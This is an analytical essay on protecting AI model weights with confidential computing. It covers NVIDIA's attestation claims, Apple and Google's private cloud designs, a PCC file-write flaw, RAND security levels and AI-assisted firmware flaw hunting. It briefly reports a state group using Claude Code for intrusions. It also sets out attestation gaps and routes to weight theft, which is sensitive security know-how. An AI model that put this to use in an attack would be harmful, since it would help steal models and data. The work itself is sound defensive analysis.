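NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* makes the most ambitious case that it is. Model owners fear that the infrastructure provider will steal their weights, the provider fears malicious code from its tenants, and the owners of sensitive data trust neither. NVIDIA proposes to solve this with confidential computing, with the model's key released only after attestation.

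Confidential computing makes it much harder for administrators to copy the weights. On an ordinary cloud server, many of them could do it with a few commands, but on a confidential server they need a firmware flaw, physical tools or help from a vendor. A vendor that helped would risk its reputation, because a malicious release leaves a signed file that somebody might later find. VentureBeat similarly argues that security managers could verify a cloud provider cryptographically instead of relying on its contract.

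Gu and colleagues dispute how much anyone can verify about confidential computing, though they do not reject it. Besides the closed code and missing specifications, they point out that NVIDIA added protection on top of older parts to stay compatible with existing software. Because of that design, a reviewer would have to analyze each data path separately even if NVIDIA published everything.

Signatures and measurements make NVIDIA's closed firmware easier to manage if someone reviews it competently, because one review would cover every GPU that runs the same image. Until that review takes place, those GPUs share any undiscovered flaw.

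Because there are only three vendors, a tenant can investigate them far more thoroughly than it can investigate every administrator at several data centers. But an intelligence service can also concentrate its effort on those three, and success against one would give it access to many tenants.

Encryption between endpoints is the strongest part of the case for isolation, because no one has to trust the devices in between. The attestation gap that Yin and Wang found in the GPU switches' control software matters much less for confidentiality if the operator cannot obtain the GPUs' keys.

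The value of the claim also depends on how a laboratory acts on it. NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing lets frontier developers "securely scale across global infrastructure", so a laboratory might place its weights in a data center it would otherwise have avoided. If a firmware flaw then exposed the model, the laboratory would be worse off than if it had used ordinary servers in a building it controlled. Confidential computing is a good extra barrier against remote attackers and individual administrators, but a poor reason to send valuable weights to an operator with both the motive and the skill to attack the hardware.

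### How vendors describe whole racks

Marketing for confidential racks tends to promise protection without saying from whom. Supermicro, for example, says its GB300 systems can host large-scale training while preventing exposure of prompts, weights or outputs, but it doesn't specify to whom. The claim is especially doubtful because the Grace processors in these systems cannot run CVMs.

VentureBeat writes that Vera Rubin "encrypts every bus" across the rack. NVIDIA's own list covers NVLink and the connections among processors, GPUs and other devices, but not the simple management buses that connect a BMC to power supplies and sensors. Encrypting a bus also does not protect data at either end, where the chips decrypt it.

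Attestation proves only that someone with a particular key signed a particular set of measurements, so a report forged with a stolen key would also pass. NVIDIA therefore overstates what attestation shows when it writes that, in its zero-trust architecture, the model stays encrypted until the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure".

Attestation at startup does not show that a system stays uncompromised while it runs. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, says attestation proves that hardware and firmware "remain in a known and uncompromised state at runtime", but NVIDIA describes the attestation exchange as "typically a one-time startup event". Repeating the exchange would still miss a takeover that leaves the measurements unchanged.

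NVIDIA is more careful elsewhere. Its architecture for confidential containers excludes application flaws, attacks on availability, and network and storage security outside the protected hardware. NVIDIA also tells customers that confidential computing does not by itself certify a workload. These limits belong next to the main claim, because a buyer who reads only that claim could reasonably assume the protection covers everything in the rack.

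NVIDIA's central claim for Vera Rubin is that the rack forms "a unified security domain" which keeps models and training data isolated throughout the AI lifecycle. A version that a tenant could test might read:

Once a tenant has checked all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 against a published list of firmware hashes, an attacker who controls the host software, management controllers and network but has no physical access to the hardware cannot read the tenant's weights or training data. The NVLink switches handle only ciphertext. The protection against this attacker depends on NVIDIA's firmware and signing keys and on the software the tenant runs in its CVMs. It does not cover physical attacks, interruption of the job, the size and timing of messages, or actions by NVIDIA.

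NVIDIA would have to confirm the last sentence. If the switches handle plaintext, NVIDIA should say so and add the switch firmware to the list of hashes. It could also remove physical attacks from the exclusions if it showed that the Vera processor's memory encryption resists an interposer. The rewritten claim is less useful for marketing, but a researcher could disprove it by reading the weights through a BMC.

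### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Some companies have built narrower systems that support stronger claims. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Sentry, a security company that tested the system, reports in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) that a PCC server keeps no user data after a request and sends out only log fields that Apple has approved. Before the phone sends anything, it checks that the server runs software listed in a public log.

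PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several measures beyond an ordinary confidential deployment:

- Apple counts everything from the firmware to the application code as part of the trusted computing base, including the host operating system. It does not rely only on CVMs to stop someone with privileged access to the host.
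- Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system, to which it can add entries but from which it cannot quietly remove them. This makes it harder to slip in an unapproved server.
- For components that could leak user data, at least two roots of trust from independent vendors have to support the software attestation.
- A separate CVM holds the attested keys and takes no outside input, so a flaw in the program that reads users' requests does not immediately expose the keys.

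Apple also rules out privileged access while the system is running and says it will publish all the binaries. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source host software stack for the service. Apple planned to phase in the protections over the summer, so not all of them were in place at the announcement.

Apple includes the host in the trusted base because the host could exploit side channels, and then tries to make it trustworthy through publication. This makes the trusted base larger than a CVM vendor would define it, but gives outsiders much more to examine. A laboratory could do the same with components that encryption cannot exclude from its trusted base.

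PCC leaves Apple in the trusted computing base, since Apple's devices accept any PCC software that Apple has approved and logged. On Google Cloud, the base also includes the processor, GPU and root-of-trust hardware. Researchers can study a published binary, but they don't get its source code, and closed GPU firmware remains hard to analyze even with a copy of the file.

Some of the remaining protection comes from procedures. Apple commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions PCC servers. An auditor can check whether staff followed those controls during a given period, but that is different evidence from a hash that a phone checks before every request.

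Sentry's test showed both the benefit of publication and a gap in the attestation. Apple provides a research environment that runs a genuine PCC image in a virtual machine. A Sentry researcher used it to discover that the program that prepares a server at startup did not properly check where it wrote downloaded files. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect some of the server's monitoring data.

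According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026), the redirected data included the timing and length of requests but no text from users' prompts. The altered and clean research servers looked the same in the attestation fields the researcher could inspect. Apple fixed the flaw and paid a $150,000 reward. No attack on a production server was reported.

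The software matched its published hash throughout, but the attacker changed files that the hash apparently did not cover. A training cluster has many such files, including those that configure switch partitions, the scheduler and data loading. A tenant who kept a log of binaries like Apple's but did not measure these files would have the same gap.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent service runs Gemini models on its own AI chips, called TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes AMD-based CVMs for CPU work and a "hardened" TPU platform on which nobody can open a shell or run arbitrary commands. Google says administrators cannot access user data even in an emergency.

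Anderson and colleagues trace how a phone comes to trust a server:

1. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. Google's key service, Keystore, holds the matching private key.
2. A server in a CVM presents its attestation evidence to Borg Prime, the central manager of jobs on Google's network.
3. Borg Prime checks the evidence and gives the server a signed token.
4. Keystore accepts the token and performs the decryption for that server.
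5. The server passes the request through other attested servers to a TPU, which produces the answer.

The phone therefore relies on Borg Prime to judge the hardware evidence. Google could make Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to a modified server that copied users' data. The reviewers concluded that the design strongly protects against a rogue administrator, and that data could reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. They knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had omitted.

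This is a much better claim than "Google cannot see your data" because it includes a specific adversary and an exception. Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 writing and reviewing the public report. They found timing leaks that might identify users under certain conditions, ways to deny service, and a weakness in how the communication library authenticated its opening messages. They rated the overall risk of the denial-of-service and authentication problems as low, and the timing leaks as hard to exploit.

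NCC Group excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform from its review. It reviewed the TPU platform as part of the overall architecture, while its detailed component reviews covered communication software, the front-end server, the transparency log and controls on outgoing data. The review therefore offers little assurance about the closed firmware at the bottom of the system.

Outsiders can also inspect less of Google's system than of PCC. At launch, Google published hashes of the application binaries but not the binaries themselves, so outsiders could detect that a binary had changed but not what the change did. Google's servers checked attestation evidence against internal reference values. Google planned to let experts inspect the evidence and more of the software later.

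Outside reviews often find problems in the code that connects trusted components. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 issues in Meta's comparable system, eight of them high-severity. In one of these, the remote attestation did not guarantee freshness, so a verifier might accept an old report.

### Would these designs suit training?

Apple and Google protect many users' short requests, whereas a training run is one job that lasts for months. Some of their methods carry over easily. A hardware ledger, two independent roots of trust and a separate CVM for keys would help a training cluster as much as an inference service. The ledger would be particularly useful because operators keep admitting replacement servers during a training run.

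Training has no direct equivalent of deleting all data after each request. A training run can't be stateless, because each server has to keep its part of the model from one step to the next and the cluster has to save checkpoints. An attacker who fails to get the weights one day could therefore try again later in the run. The tenant can still delete temporary data and encrypt each checkpoint with a new key.

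Removing the shell would be more valuable for training but also more disruptive. When a run fails or its results suddenly get worse, engineers want to log in and look at the servers. If a server holds weights in plaintext, anyone with such a login could also copy them. A laboratory could instead export a fixed list of measurements, such as error rates and GPU temperatures, and let engineers reproduce problems with a small model on a separate cluster. Some faults appear only at full scale, so the laboratory would probably still need an emergency access procedure that requires two people.

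Publishing every binary would reveal methods that AI companies keep secret, because training code contains the model's architecture. A company could instead publish the firmware, host software, guest kernel and drivers, and keep the training program private. The private program could reach the network only through a small published component that prevents leaks by controlling what leaves the cluster. Reviewers could then check that component without learning how the company trains its models.

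This would require discipline from researchers who are used to changing code many times a day. It would suit the final, expensive run better than early experiments, because the company normally settles most of the code before committing thousands of GPUs.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND, gives a wider framework for these choices, with five security levels (SL1 to SL5) defined by the attackers a company should be able to withstand. SL3 covers criminal groups and insiders. SL4 covers ordinary operations by the most capable cyber organizations, mainly those of states, and SL5 covers those organizations' top-priority operations.

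The report recommends confidential computing as one of several measures. SecurityWeek summarizes this as encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and decrypting them only inside a heavily protected environment. Nevo and colleagues also call for fewer people with access to the weights, fewer copies, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights.

Confidential computing contributes most at SL3. It prevents many insiders from simply copying the model, and a criminal group may not have an unpublished firmware flaw to exploit. It helps at SL4 too, but a state agency could find or buy a flaw in a widely used processor. The laboratory would then need other barriers behind the hardware.

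Closed firmware is hardest to reconcile with SL5. A state that gives the theft top priority could recruit an employee at a chip vendor, steal a signing key or alter servers during shipping. A valid signature on unexamined firmware is weak evidence against any of these. At SL5, a laboratory would need independent experts to read the source code of the GPU and processor firmware and rebuild the binaries that the cluster runs. It would also need to inspect the hardware, because flawless source code does not rule out a modified chip.

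A bandwidth limit slows the theft of model weights even if NVIDIA's firmware can't be trusted, provided that the device enforcing the limit is simple and separate from the cluster. Few other isolation claims about a training cluster depend so little on the GPU vendor. At 1 megabit per second, sending 2 TB of weights would take about six months. An attacker could still compress the weights, settle for part of them or physically remove a disk, so the limit does not replace the other measures.

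### AI and the cost of finding firmware flaws

AI models have made it less work to search closed software for flaws, but the best public evidence comes from easier targets than GPU firmware. The models that helped Moore find flaws in BMCs mostly searched Linux and other familiar kinds of program. The security processors in a GPU run specialized code with little public documentation, so the same method may work less well on them.

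Attackers have also automated much of their work. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool to find vulnerabilities, write exploits and steal credentials. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group attacked organizations' networks, not chip firmware, but the models of 2026 are more capable than the ones it used.

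To find a flaw in closed firmware, a researcher has to get the file, decrypt it if necessary, translate the machine code into readable code, look for mistakes, and test each suspected mistake on real hardware. AI helps most with translation and search, which used to take experts months. It helps less with obtaining an encrypted file or a suitable server. Encrypting firmware may therefore hinder independent researchers more than a state, which can buy the hardware and steal the source code.

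AI can also speed up attacks on flaws that the vendor has already fixed. An attacker compares the old and new files to find what changed, then writes an exploit for servers that still run the old version. A delay like the one before Dell listed NVIDIA's network-card fixes is more dangerous if an AI model can analyze the update in a day.

Defenders can use the same tools, and the vendor has the source code, design documents and test equipment. A simple calculation shows why equal progress on both sides may first make things worse. Suppose a firmware image has *n* exploitable flaws. The vendor finds and fixes each one in time with probability *d*, and an attacker finds each with probability *a*. If all these events are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least one working flaw is

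1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

For an image with five flaws, this gives:

| Attacker finds each flaw | Vendor fixes each flaw in time | Chance of at least one working flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 38% |
| 50% | 90% | 23% |

The inputs are illustrative, and real attackers and vendors probably find some of the same easy flaws first, which would help the vendor. Still, the calculation suggests that moderately good tools are dangerous when everyone has them, and that very good tools favor the vendor because it can repair the code. A vendor can avoid much of the dangerous period, when tools are only moderately good, by searching its firmware with the best available models before release and getting fixes to operators quickly.

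Keeping the source code closed gives NVIDIA a head start over attackers, but it also prevents anyone else from using a better model to check the code as thoroughly as NVIDIA can. Giving approved reviewers the source code would keep most of the head start and add defenders. The most urgent code to review is in the chip's read-only memory, because NVIDIA cannot patch it after manufacture. A flaw that a future model finds there would remain exploitable for as long as the GPUs stay in use.
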